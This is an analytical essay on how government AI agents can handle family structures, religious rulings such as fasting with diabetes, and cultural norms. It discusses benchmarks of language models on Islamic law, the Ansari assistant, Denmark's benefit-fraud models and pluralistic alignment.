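### A form for two parents

A hypothetical family-benefit form is a fair test of these approaches. It requires an identity number, an income and a signature from both the father and the mother, and any application with a blank is rejected. An AI agent helps people fill it in. Of 1,000 families who apply, 820 have two parents at home, 90 have a widowed or divorced parent, 50 have a parent working abroad, and 40 have grandparents raising the children.

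An agency that relied on a values survey might learn that 85 per cent of the public think children should grow up with both parents. Salma may well agree, but she still cannot obtain her late husband's signature. An agent that matched the survey perfectly would have no reason to flag that the form does not work for 180 families.

Bravansky and colleagues' approach does much better. Designers could watch 30 people fill in the form, including some from each kind of family, and talk to the clerks who deal with the failures. They might find that widows enter a brother's identity number because the field can't be left blank, and that divorced women give up when asked for the date of the divorce. They would probably learn this within a week or two.

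But if the agent learned from completed forms, it would learn to put a widow's brother in the father's box. Another system might then count the brother's salary, and Salma, who had already lost a pension because of a dead man's wages, would lose this benefit too.

The anthropological objection applies here because the same entry can have different meanings. A brother's number in the father's box could mean that he supports the children, that he only lent his number, or that a clerk told the applicant to put something there. The Jordanian applicant who invented 300 dinars of income to get past an error message left a similarly misleading record. The agency can tell these cases apart without three years of fieldwork, but somebody has to ask the applicants what they meant.

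The form's defenders are also right that it suits 82 per cent of families and that asking for two incomes makes it harder for a couple to hide one. The agency can keep this check by first asking whether the children have another parent whose income the law counts. It can confirm a death from its own records and let people leave out the reason for a separation. If the extra question takes ten seconds, the 1,000 families together spend less than three hours answering it.

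The agency can then write behavioural requirements. The agent must accept an application from one parent unless the law makes the benefit depend on details of the other. It must not enter a relative in a parent's place unless the applicant confirms that the relative has that role. Testers can check both requirements with an invented family of each kind.

The 40 families in which grandparents raise the children are still difficult to handle. Suppose a mother has legal custody but works in another city, while the grandmother feeds the children and buys their shoes. Interviews could establish who spends the money, and an anthropologist could explain what each woman thinks she owes the other. Someone still has to decide who receives the payment, and the two women may disagree.

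## Religious norms and the limits of writing them as rules

A health service can learn from a survey that most people in a town fast during Ramadan, when Muslims neither eat nor drink from dawn to sunset, but the survey can't establish whether Amina, Salma's elderly neighbour who injects insulin for diabetes, should fast. Most believers would say this question has a right answer even if everyone in the town gets it wrong, and that the answer comes from scripture and people qualified to interpret it.

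Recognised religious scholars often give different answers to the same question, and the right answer for one person may depend on her intentions, needs and alternatives. This makes a designer's work harder than it first seems, even though software can search texts and store rulings.

### One law, several valid rulings

Islamic law begins with the Qur'an and the hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Jurists extend these sources through analogy and the consensus of earlier scholars. Their traditions became schools of law (madhhabs), each with its own methods. Sunni Muslims recognise four main schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), and Shi'i Muslims have others.

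The four Sunni schools accept one another as legitimate even when they disagree. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar et al., 2026) gives the example of saying the five daily prayers in congregation. The Shafi'i school considers this a duty of the community, met if enough people attend. Hanbalis consider it a duty of each individual, and Malikis only recommend it. If an engineer stores one of these rulings as "the Islamic rule", the system will misinform followers of the other schools, even though the ruling is correct.

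A fast requires intention as well as abstinence. Someone who eats and drinks nothing until sunset because she was too busy has not fasted. The schools differ on when a person must form the intention. Shafi'is and Hanbalis require it every night of Ramadan, Malikis generally accept a single intention at the start of the month, and Hanafis allow it until about midday. A record of Amina's meals would not show whether or when she formed the intention to fast.

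Many rules also give way to necessity. The Qur'an forbids pork, but adds that someone whom hunger compels to eat it does not sin. Jurists drew two maxims from this. The first is that necessity makes forbidden things permissible, and the second limits the exception to what the need requires, so a starving traveller may eat only enough to survive. To apply these maxims, somebody has to judge how serious the need is and whether there was an alternative. A designer could list some typical emergencies in advance, but not all of them.

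People who are unsure can ask a mufti, a scholar qualified to give religious opinions, for a fatwa. A fatwa is advice, usually to one questioner about her own situation, and unlike a judge's decision it does not bind her. The mufti may ask about her health, income or family before answering, so two people who ask in the same words can properly receive different answers. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) cites the fourteenth-century jurist Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya, who considered it an error to ignore context, since one principle can lead to different outcomes in different circumstances. This is a problem for systems that search stored fatwas, because the text may omit the facts that decided the answer.

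Other religions combine the same elements differently. Observant Jews fast for about 25 hours on Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement, but Jewish law also puts saving life before the fast. According to the Talmud, if a sick person says she needs to eat, others should feed her even if the doctors disagree, because she knows her own suffering best. If she says she can manage and a doctor says she can't, they should follow the doctor. Rabbis advise some patients to eat and drink in small, measured amounts with pauses between them, which breaches the fast less than a meal would.

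Small amounts would not help Amina, since even one deliberate sip breaks a Ramadan fast. But a Muslim who recovers can make up the missed day later, whereas Yom Kippur has no substitute date. A chatbot with one general rule for "religious fasting and illness" would mislead either Muslims or Jews.

### Testing what models know

Several research groups have tested how well language models know Islamic law. Elmahjub and colleagues wrote 718 questions from 38 legal works, which span about 1,200 years and seven schools. The questions range from naming a book's author to explaining the reason behind a ruling or applying it to a new case. Nine models answered from memory, and OpenAI's o3 model graded their answers against the reference answers. Two experts in Islamic law independently graded a sample of 140 and largely agreed with o3.

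The best model, GPT-5, answered 67.7 per cent of the questions correctly, and 21.3 per cent of its answers contained false or invented material. Leading models declined to answer fewer than 4 per cent of the questions. They did worst on questions that required exact knowledge. GPT-5 correctly explained the reasons for rulings 78 per cent of the time, but correctly listed the conditions set by a particular book only 47 per cent of the time. Users who had read its good explanations would have little reason to doubt its lists.

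The researchers also gave each model a few solved examples before the question, a common way to improve answers. In a separate test, they used 51 questions that each contained a false assumption to see whether the models would accept it. One question asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa set for a contract in which the buyer pays now for later delivery, although he set six.

| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with examples | False assumptions accepted without examples (of 51) | False assumptions accepted with examples (of 51) |
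|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.4% | 67.7% | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% | 65.6% | 3 | 4 |
| Grok-4 | 64.4% | 61.7% | 6 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.2% | 62.8% | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.7% | 48.9% | 20 | 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.4% | 46.8% | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.4% | 32.7% | 41 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8% | 31.0% | 38 | 37 |

Across the nine models, the examples raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.1 percentage points and raised the acceptance of false assumptions from 37.3 to 40.7 per cent. Examples that show a model what a good answer looks like can't supply a rule it never learned.

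The false-assumption result is less alarming for patients than it sounds, because the error in 45 of the 51 questions concerned a book's author, school or century, and only six questions misstated legal conditions. The main score is also a weak measure of how models handle disagreement, since 267 of the 718 questions ask whether a particular book discusses a particular concept and only five ask for a comparison between schools. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

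Scores are higher when models only have to recognise the right answer. Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions about the Qur'an, hadith and law, and scores ranged from 39.8 to 93.8 per cent. The two Gulf models that governments might choose for their cultural fit, Jais and a small version of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, scored 63.4 and 59.5 per cent, far behind the best American models.

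The most original part of this test is a set of 800 questions in which all four options are correct, each according to a different Sunni school. A model with no preference would choose each school about 25 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came close to this, but GPT-5.1 gave the Hanbali answer in 35.6 per cent of cases. The paper reports that after a correction for testing so many models, only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a statistically significant preference. Unless GPT-5.1 left many questions unanswered, this is hard to reconcile with its figure, which would mean about 285 Hanbali answers when about 200 would be expected by chance.

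A public service shouldn't aim to spread its answers evenly among the four Sunni schools of law. If a model chose evenly among the schools without naming them, a Maliki user would get the Maliki ruling only a quarter of the time. She would be better off with a model that always gave the Hanbali ruling and labeled it as Hanbali, because she would know it came from a different school.

*A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi et al., 2026) presents IslamicTurathBench, which has 3,465 questions from 35 classical and modern works. Ten systems scored 0.84 out of 1 on average when given the relevant passage, but 0.57 on open questions without one. Even the best system, Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. GPT-5.1's stated confidence in its answers to the open questions averaged about 25 points too high on a 100-point scale.

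Three professors of Islamic studies also answered 148 of the questions and scored 0.75 overall, against 0.90 for Gemini 3 Pro. But they had no reference books and had to answer outside their specialities, and on open questions the scores were close, at 0.75 to 0.77. A specialist with a library would probably do much better. The law questions come entirely from works by Shafi'i scholars, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model knows Hanafi or Maliki law.

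Test designers have to limit disagreement to score answers reliably. Gaben and colleagues name the school or source in the question where necessary. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) notes that many Islamic questions have several valid answers, and its test uses only questions that have one. IslamTrust, a 2025 test by Abderraouf Lahmar and colleagues, measures agreement with ethical positions that Muslims broadly share. Abdelaal and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 66.5 per cent on it. These are reasonable choices for researchers, but a public chatbot can't make them. Amina won't mention a school when she asks about her fast, and she may not know which one she follows.

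Automated judges add some uncertainty. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 50 essays each from GPT-4o and two Islamic assistants, Ansari and Fanar. One AI judge gave GPT-4o a higher average score for Islamic accuracy than Ansari (3.93 against 3.68 out of 5), but another compared the same essays side by side and picked Ansari's as the most accurate on 42 of the 50 topics.

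### What Ansari's users ask

The AI assistant Ansari has been in public use since June 2023. In *Ansari*, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) describe what they learned from more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages. When a question arrives, a language model decides whether to search the Qur'an, hadith collections, commentaries or a roughly 18,000-page encyclopedia of Islamic law. It reads the results and can search again, up to ten searches in total, but may cite only what it has found.

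The team sorted a sample of 10,000 Ansari conversations by purpose. Users wanted help practising Islam about as often as they wanted to understand it. Some asked about anaesthesia during a fast, or how to motivate a teenager who had stopped praying. Imams used Ansari to draft sermons. A small group wrote in grief or crisis, and the developers instructed the assistant to respond to them warmly and give helpline numbers before anything else. A government assistant will probably receive some messages like these, even if its designers expect only questions about permits.

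Ansari searches reliable sources but still makes mistakes. On IslamicLegalBench it answered 64.5 per cent of questions correctly and gave false or invented material in 21.4 per cent, about the same as GPT-5 without any search. But it accepted only two of the 51 false assumptions. In the team's own trial during Ramadan, human raters found no invented material in 34 answers, but the sample was so small that the true rate could still be 8 per cent. Ansari also gave users the previous year's dates for Ramadan. The Islamic year is about 11 days shorter than the solar one, so those dates would be about 11 days late. A patient using them to book a medication review "just before Ramadan" would already be fasting at the appointment.

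The most useful lesson for governments is about the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Kadous and colleagues describe theirs as a theological document as much as a technical one. It identifies Ansari as an assistant in the Sunni tradition and instructs it to present the main positions, put consensus first and avoid declaring one legitimate view correct. It also forbids promoting minority opinions as mainstream, so somebody has to decide which opinions count as minority ones. Even with these instructions, Ansari leans towards the Shafi'i school on the test with four correct options.

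A further test measured whether assistants hold their position when users press them. Adding one page of instructions raised Ansari's score from 0.48 to 0.84. Whoever is allowed to edit that page can considerably influence the religious advice people receive. The Ansari project publishes its prompt so that scholars and users can criticise it, and a ministry whose assistant answers religious questions has even more reason to publish its own.

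### Applying a ruling and having the authority to give it

To apply the general rule that illness can excuse someone from fasting to Amina's case, the chatbot would need information about her type of diabetes, her doses, how well her kidneys work and whether her blood sugar has recently fallen too low. It would also need a way to decide whose medical opinion counts, since some classical jurists accepted only a Muslim doctor's word, while many modern scholars accept any competent doctor's.

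Most of the religious bodies that have considered the matter would not regard an AI's answer as a fatwa, even if it were correct and fitted her case. Elmahjub and colleagues report that the council of Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas because they lack a mufti's wisdom. The medieval jurist Ibn Abd al-Barr required a mufti to have moral integrity, which accuracy cannot replace. States also restrict who may issue fatwas. In 2010 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia limited public fatwas to members of the Council of Senior Scholars, so an agency there could break the rules by publishing its own ruling, even a sound one.

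There is a good argument for letting a chatbot *report* a ruling and say who gave it. People already look up rulings in books, which isn't considered impersonating a mufti, and many users have no scholar nearby or are too embarrassed to ask one. The argument is weaker for letting a chatbot compose a ruling, because Amina can't tell a new ruling in confident Arabic from an old one. Some users will treat the chatbot as an authority regardless, and Kadous and colleagues doubt that any engineering can fully remove this risk.

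### Amina asks whether she may fast

Two weeks before Ramadan, Amina writes to the health service's chatbot: "I take insulin. May I fast this year?" The Qur'an excuses people who are ill and tells them to make up the days later. Jurists agree on this exemption, and in 2009 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of scholars from many Muslim countries, ruled that people with diabetes must not fast if doctors expect it to harm them seriously. The danger is real for some people on insulin, since their blood sugar can fall low enough to make them lose consciousness. The service could respond in four ways:

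| Reply | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to discuss religion | The state gives no religious advice | She may fast without any medical advice |
| Refer her to a religious authority | A qualified person can ask about her case | She may wait too long, and the scholar may lack her medical details |
| Cite one official ruling | It is short, and named scholars are responsible for it | It may not be her school's ruling |
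| Present several rulings | It reflects real disagreement | She has to choose, and may think that the danger is also in dispute |

Refusing to discuss fasting does not protect the many patients who fast whatever anyone tells them. In a survey of 12,243 people with diabetes in 13 countries, published in 2004, Ibrahim Salti and colleagues found that 43 per cent of those with type 1 diabetes and 79 per cent of those with type 2 had fasted for at least 15 days of Ramadan. Severe low blood sugar was several times as common during Ramadan as in other months. A chatbot that ends the conversation when it detects the word "fast" loses its best chance to send Amina to a nurse.

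Referral suits the religious part of her question better, provided someone can answer in time. Suppose 1,000 patients ask in the two weeks before Ramadan and the fatwa office can take 40 calls a day. The office would need 25 days to answer them all, so some patients would not hear back until well into Ramadan. Elmahjub and colleagues describe a Saudi "Fatwa Robot" that reduces this problem. It answers from fatwas that scholars have already approved and connects users to a scholar when a question goes beyond them.

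An official ruling is the easiest reply to check, because religious and medical staff can approve its exact words. But some details vary between schools of Islamic law. If Amina will never be able to fast safely, the Hanafi, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools require her to feed a poor person for each missed day, while Malikis generally only recommend it. At $4 a meal, 30 days would cost $120. If Amina is a Maliki with little money, an official ruling from another school could make her think she owes this amount when her own scholars would not require it.

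Presenting several rulings avoids that mistake, and Malaysian scholars whom Elmahjub and colleagues cite recommend that AI systems either name their school or draw on several sources. But a long list is hard for a worried patient to use. If it puts a rare opinion beside a widely accepted one, she may believe that scholars are evenly divided. She may also pick the ruling she was hoping for, which could be the easiest or, if she badly wants to fast, the strictest.

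The chatbot can use different methods for different parts of the question. It should give the medical warning first and without qualification, then state the exemption that scholars agree on, and mention the disagreement over feeding the poor only if Amina asks about missed days. A reasonable reply might read: "Please don't skip or change your insulin. Fasting may be dangerous for you, and I can't judge that from here. A diabetes nurse can see you before Ramadan begins. Muslim scholars agree that illness can excuse a person from fasting. Here is the official ruling, and the number of a scholar you can ask about your own case."

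The service should also test how the model handles false assumptions that could hurt someone. Amina might write, "Since insulin breaks the fast, how long can I wait between injections?" The Fiqh Academy held in 1997 that injections do not break a fast unless they supply nourishment. A model that accepted her assumption would help her plan to miss her doses.

### Services that never mention religion

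A system can also fail believers when no one has mentioned religion. Bilal, an invented student, asks a public education assistant how to pay $9,000 in fees. He could take a state loan at 3 per cent interest and repay about $87 a month for ten years, or pay the university in nine interest-free instalments of $1,000. The assistant ranks options by monthly cost and shows only the loan. Bilal believes that God forbids interest, so he gives up his place, although an uncle would have helped him pay the instalments.

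The assistant could not have solved this by assuming that Muslims refuse such loans. Some scholars permit a student loan as a necessity when there is no other way to study, and some argue that interest that only keeps up with inflation is not the kind the Qur'an forbids. In Britain, enough Muslim students avoid interest that the government promised an alternative form of student finance. Parliament created the legal power to offer it in 2017, but students were still waiting eight years later.

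A better assistant would describe the options fully, without drawing conclusions about Bilal. It would say that the loan charges interest and list the ways to pay without it. This would also help an atheist who wants to avoid debt. Similarly, a pharmacy service can state that a capsule contains pork gelatine, which is useful to Muslims, Jews and vegetarians, without needing to know which of these a customer is.

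Appointments are harder because the system often chooses for people. Suppose a job centre's agent gives each jobseeker the first free slot for a compulsory interview and stops the benefit of anyone who doesn't come. This unintentionally forces a Muslim man with a slot at one o'clock on Friday to choose between the main congregational prayer of the week and his income. A slot late on a winter Friday afternoon could create the same problem for an observant Jew, whose Sabbath begins at sunset.

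### Asking everyone the same question

To avoid such clashes, the job centre needs to know who can't come at certain times. It could use software to infer people's religion from their names. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 jobseekers attend Friday prayers, and the software marks 1,500 people as Muslim, of whom 700 attend. It would wrongly count 800 people as attending and miss 300 who do, including converts who kept their old names.

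A more accurate guess would not make this acceptable. The job centre would still have a list of supposed Muslims, most of whom had never agreed to be on it, and another department might later use it to look for fraud, as the Dutch tax administration used nationality. European data-protection law gives special protection to data that reveal religious beliefs. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data, in that case a person's sexual orientation from their spouse's name.

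Alternatively, the job centre can ask all 10,000 people, "Are there days or times when you can't come?" If each answer takes five seconds, all the answers take about 14 hours. The question works for Muslims and Jews, as well as for a nurse on night shifts or a father who collects his children at three. Nobody has to give a reason, and believers don't have to ask for a favour.

This seems the best general solution, but it has some weaknesses. A person who always blocks out Friday lunchtime reveals much about his religion, so the agency should store only the times, delete them when no longer needed, and keep them out of other systems. Some people will leave the question blank because they distrust the state or fear that a caseworker will think them lazy, so they also need an easy way to reschedule appointments. The question also doesn't help people who don't know what to ask for, such as a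 patient who would object to gelatine but hasn't been told about it.

Neutral questions also stop working when a service can't meet everyone's requests. If half the jobseekers want to avoid the same hours and the centre can't do without those hours, it has to decide whether prayer counts for more than football practice. It must then ask for reasons, and an official has to judge them. An agency should therefore first try to make such conflicts rarer, for example by opening one evening a week.

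### Neutral states and established religions

How much religious content a public service should offer depends partly on what people think a state is for. France separated church and state in 1905, and the republic has not officially recognised or funded any religion since. In the United Arab Emirates, the constitution makes Islam the official religion and Islamic law a principal source of legislation. The role of an established religion also varies between countries. Denmark and England have established churches, but few people there would expect a tax chatbot to discuss religious doctrine.

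Defenders of neutrality argue that the state has no competence to decide religious questions. A secular health ministry can employ people who know whether insulin is safe, but it has nobody who can say whether God accepts Amina's fast. If it answers, it sides with one Muslim against another and spends the taxes of people who reject both views. Believers can leave a mosque whose imam they distrust, but they can't easily leave their government. Many religious people support neutrality because it also protects their faith from government ministers.

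Those who favour an established religion reply that no state is neutral. In France, Sunday is the usual day of rest and the Ascension and the Assumption are public holidays, so a practising Christian rarely has to ask for time off to worship, while a Muslim has to ask every Friday. A state with an official religion is at least open about favouring it. It can also train scholars and hold them responsible for what they teach, whereas many citizens would otherwise turn to an anonymous preacher or a chatbot made abroad. If most citizens want help with their religious duties, they may see it as a public service like any other. A state with an official religion can also accommodate other religions. The UAE, for example, has had a separate civil family law for non-Muslims since 2023.

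Defenders of neutrality tend to underestimate the risk that a public service will withhold useful facts because they concern religion. A French hospital's chatbot can tell Amina that illness is a recognised exemption without endorsing the rule, just as it could tell her when the mosque opens. It could also put her in touch with a chaplain, since the law of 1905 itself allows public money for hospital chaplains. Neutrality would only stop it from presenting a religious ruling as the state's own.

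A service in a state with an official religion may instead treat every question as religious. When a Catholic office worker in the Gulf asks whether he may eat lunch at his desk during Ramadan, he needs to know the law and his employer's rules, and an explanation of the duty to fast would not help him. The same service might add unrequested religious advice to a reply about loans or divorce. Offering such advice as an option would be more considerate, since a devout user can accept it with one tap.

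Naming an official religion also doesn't settle which of its scholars the state means. Ansari's developers settled this by making the assistant Sunni in its prompt. A private project may do this because Shi'i users can choose a different assistant. A national assistant with the same instruction would answer Shi'i citizens from outside their own tradition, and they could not turn to another government instead.

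## When dignity, benefit and community values conflict

A ministry that instructs its assistant to answer as a Sunni has at least put that choice in writing, so Shi'i citizens can object to it. The majority's customs can also enter a government's software without anyone choosing them. Denmark's checks for benefit fraud, for example, included an assumption about how many people normally share a home.

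### How a household becomes suspicious

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines the models that Denmark's benefits authority uses to look for fraud. The authority, Udbetaling Danmark (2024), puts its yearly payments at 260 billion kroner. One model, "Really Single", checks people who receive extra pension or child allowance because they have no partner. Someone who hides a partner takes money that the law doesn't give her, so the authority has good reason to check. But no register lists secret partners, and the model has to work with what the registers do contain. An ordinary norm then becomes a risk score in four steps:

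1. Most older people in Denmark live alone or with a partner, and few live with their children and grandchildren.
2. Public registers record who lives at each address and how many rooms it has.
3. The model repeatedly splits claimants into groups by these and other data, and picks out those who differ most from the rest.
4. The most unusual cases go on a list, from which staff open investigations.

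In a 2022 study cited by Amnesty, the share of older people living in extended families was 3 per cent among the Danish majority, 14 per cent among Arabs, 22 per cent among people from Turkey and 41 per cent among people from Pakistan. In a simplified example with 9,000 pensioners from the majority and 1,000 from Pakistan, a model that flags everyone in an extended family would flag 270 people in the first group and 410 in the second. Pakistanis would be a tenth of the pensioners but 60 per cent of those flagged, even though the model has no data on anyone's origin. The real model uses many other inputs, so the actual gap could be much smaller.

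An extended family is also weak evidence of a hidden partner. The authority's guidelines define cohabiting as sharing a household with someone one could marry, and a grandmother can't marry her son. (The guidelines add that people can count as cohabiting without being a couple, which leaves caseworkers a lot of room.)

In the authority's defence, many of its suspicions are correct. In 2023, 54 per cent of the "Really Single" cases it opened turned out to be legitimate, so it presumably found something wrong in the other 46 per cent. The British government is testing machine learning to choose which benefit claims to review, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes researchers who say only 21 per cent of reviews there find a payment error. But an average can hide a large difference between groups. If 100 people flagged for their household size included 20 with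 errors, and 100 flagged for other reasons included 72, the overall rate would still be 46 per cent.

Nobody outside the authority can check for such a difference. In *How We Did It*, an account for the investigative journalism network GIJN, Amnesty's researchers write that the authority refused to share its code and data and said it held no demographic figures. They could therefore show a risk of discrimination but could not measure whether it occurred. Udbetaling Danmark replies that the law doesn't allow it to use data on ethnicity or religion. This rule keeps ethnicity data out of the model, but it also prevents the authority from checking whether the model disadvantages an ethnic group. An independent statistics office could link the authority's data to ethnicity data once and publish only the totals.

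The authority uses a second model, "Model Abroad", to find pensioners and parents who may have left Denmark and kept their benefits. The model scores their ties to other countries, using data such as citizenship, travel and property, and the authority concentrates on people with medium or strong ties outside the European Economic Area. An official told Amnesty that foreign citizens have more reason to move home when they retire. The authority says that ties to Denmark count for more than ties abroad, and that citizenship alone gives only a weak score. In its check on pensions taken abroad, software filtered out 98 per cent of pensioners, and staff opened 351 cases in 2023 and made 36 decisions, worth 9.2 million kroner. The average of about 256,000 kroner per decision is a serious sum, but staff made only about one decision for every ten cases they opened.

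Amnesty believes that the models amount to social scoring, which the EU's AI Act bans, and the authority rejects this. The ban seems to depend on whether the data are relevant. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* places fraud detection outside the ban if it uses relevant data and proportionate safeguards. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes among its examples of banned practices a welfare agency that estimates fraud from data such as ethnic origin or skin colour. A house in Pakistan is some evidence that a pensioner lives there, a Pakistani passport is much weaker evidence, and living with one's grandchildren in Copenhagen is no evidence of it.

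The norm can cause harm without software. A man who had been married for 46 years told Amnesty International that his municipality had asked him to register as separated because his wife lived in a nursing home.

### Two women and four rules

In trying to protect public money for society's benefit, the Danish authority may have treated some families' customs as grounds for suspicion. An agency that expects such a conflict needs a way to resolve it. Four common methods give different results for two women in an invented country.

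Hana, who is unmarried, has just had a baby. The law lets a mother register a birth alone, but custom is strongly against it. Mariam, who is 34, wants a passport, but the law requires a male relative's consent and her brother refuses to give it. Agents may soon handle both kinds of application in real countries, since an official quoted by The National named birth certificates and passport renewals among the services that the UAE's assistant Mira could improve.

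| | Hana's registration | Mariam's passport |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the law as written | Register the baby and ask only what the law requires | Ask for the consent, and refuse without it |
| Hold a rights floor | Register the baby, and don't share the record with anyone who might punish Hana | Refuse nothing automatically; explain how to challenge the brother's decision and pass the case to an official |
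| Leave the state a margin of appreciation | Register the baby, but let the state decide details such as the wording of the certificate | Follow the national rule unless a supervising court has rejected it |
| Let the user choose | Ask Hana where to send letters and whom to inform | Ask Mariam whether she wants her family involved, though she still needs the consent |

Following the law protects Hana from her neighbours' opinions, and both women can find out the rule in advance. But software can make a bad law more effective. Until 2019, Saudi men could use a government app, Absher, to allow or forbid travel by the women under their guardianship. The app caught missing permissions that a clerk might sometimes have overlooked. Defenders of following the law reply that an engineer who may ignore the law that restricts Mariam could also ignore the one that protects Hana, and that governments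 can change bad laws. Saudi Arabia did so in August 2019, when it allowed women over 21 to obtain passports and travel without a guardian's permission. The defenders' reply is a good argument against software that secretly disobeys the law. But a law that requires consent doesn't oblige a ministry to send the brother reminders or automate the refusal, so the ministry can choose not to build those features.

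A rights floor is a minimum of individual rights that no cultural, religious or majority preference may override. Hana's case is easy because the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to register children immediately after birth. Every UN member except the United States has ratified it. For Mariam, a floor that includes equality between the sexes would rule out the consent requirement. But an agent can't repeal that requirement, and if it issued a passport without the consent, border guards might cancel the passport at the airport. The most the agent can do is avoid contacting her relatives without her agreement, tell her about any court that can overrule her brother, and leave any refusal to an official who must sign it.

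Governments may object that outsiders set the floor. Saudi Arabia, for example, joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000 on the condition that Islamic law prevails where the two conflict. Defenders of the floor can answer that disagreement about guardianship doesn't make the rest of it doubtful. Hardly any government openly argues that a newborn should have no legal identity, and some local accounts of dignity, such as Kamali's reading of karama, also support equal worth. This reply is convincing in Hana's case but much less so in Mariam's, because her right is the one in dispute.

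The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the Council of Europe's member states, gives governments a "margin of appreciation", or room to decide how to balance a right against other public interests. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), a case about a schoolchildren's handbook that included a chapter on sex, it reasoned that European countries did not share a single idea of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge local needs. The court allows a wide margin where states disagree about morals but a narrow one where a state treats the sexes differently.

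Both women would probably win before this court. In *Marckx v Belgium* (1979), an unmarried mother complained that Belgian law did not recognise her as her daughter's legal parent from birth. The court accepted that a state may encourage the traditional family, but not by putting other families at a disadvantage. In *Konstantin Markin v Russia* (2012), a serviceman had asked for the parental leave that servicewomen received. The court held that tradition and prevailing attitudes are not enough to justify treating men and women differently.

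Critics of the margin say it can leave minorities unprotected from the majority. In 2014 the court accepted France's ban on full-face veils in public places as a way to protect the conditions of "living together". The UN Human Rights Committee, applying a different treaty, concluded in 2018 that the same ban violated women's rights. The court's defenders reply that judges always examine a government's reasons. But no judge examines an agent's decision before Mariam receives it, and if her country is not subject to such a court, applying the margin amounts to following national law. The doctrine is more useful to the people who write an agent's rules, who can ask what reasons the government has given for each rule.

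Letting users choose respects both women who value the custom and those who don't. Mariam may want her father involved, and an agent shouldn't assume that she finds this insulting. But Hana can't choose to leave her baby unregistered, because the baby has rights too. A relative may also be watching when either woman answers. Supporters of user choice would say that family pressure doesn't justify letting officials decide instead. The agent can ask sensitive questions separately, let people change their answers later and keep details out of text messages. These measures help, but Mariam still can't choose an option that the law has removed.

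An agency can combine these approaches. The law determines what the agent may file, the rights floor determines what it must never do by itself, and the user decides the rest. Hana would get her certificate. Mariam still wouldn't have a passport, but she would know who had refused it and whether anyone could overrule him.

### Three forms of pluralism

Some AI researchers hope to avoid choosing between values by building models that reflect several of them. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism. Suppose someone asks whether an adult woman should need her brother's consent to travel:

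- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable.)
- A steerable model answers from a chosen point of view, such as that of a particular school of law.
- A distributional model mirrors a population. If 55 per cent of people would say yes, so do 55 of every 100 replies.

The first form suits a student who wants to understand the debate, the second suits a believer who wants her own tradition's answer, and the third suits a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying to run it.

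An agent can take only one action in each case, however. Suppose 70 per cent of the public think that the state should register Hana's baby in the ordinary way, and 30 per cent think that it should not. An Overton-pluralistic agent can describe both views, but it still has to either file the form or leave it unfiled. A steerable agent set to the majority view always files the form, so Hana's chance of success is 100 per cent. A distributional agent files it for 70 of every 100 mothers in her position, so her chance is 70 per cent. Her chance can't be both, so no agent can satisfy all three definitions when it acts.

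Mirroring the public would leave each case to chance, which is as indefensible here as it was in advice about Amina's care. Steering would at least make decisions consistent, but people would still disagree about who should do it, such as Hana, her father or the ministry. Presenting a range of views still makes sense in conversation, as long as Hana doesn't have to read a debate about unmarried mothers before she can register her child.

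### Whose feedback trains the model

The conflict also arises earlier, when developers train a model on people's ratings of its replies. Dalia Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated replies as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27.9 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. An agency whose raters are mostly men might therefore unintentionally get an assistant that is ruder than many women would accept.

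How developers handle disagreement among raters also matters. If three of five raters find a reply acceptable and two find it toxic, a majority vote records it as acceptable and discards the two objections. Keeping all five ratings preserves the fact that some raters objected. In the experiment, models trained with the disagreement preserved reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than models trained on majority votes.

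This doesn't mean an agency should always defer to whoever objects most. If some raters consider any friendly reply to an unmarried mother offensive, giving their objections more weight could make the assistant colder to Hana. The study covers only two countries, and its raters judged the wording of replies, so it can't show how such training would affect passport decisions.

### Aspirations instead of attitudes

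Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers shouldn't train AI to match people's present preferences at all, but should align it with "our aspirations, not our flaws". They propose that a model should aim to be competent within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It should adapt freely to local language and conventions, and to real differences of value, such as how much weight to give family or individual choice. It should not adopt local values that break those constraints.

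Their best example is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get a job or a service. In surveys they cite, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting jobs this way was common, and a quarter of Jordanians had used connections to obtain public services. Similarly, 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain services. An agent that learned from local practice would help applicants find a connection in the right office, though most of the same people would probably prefer not to need one.

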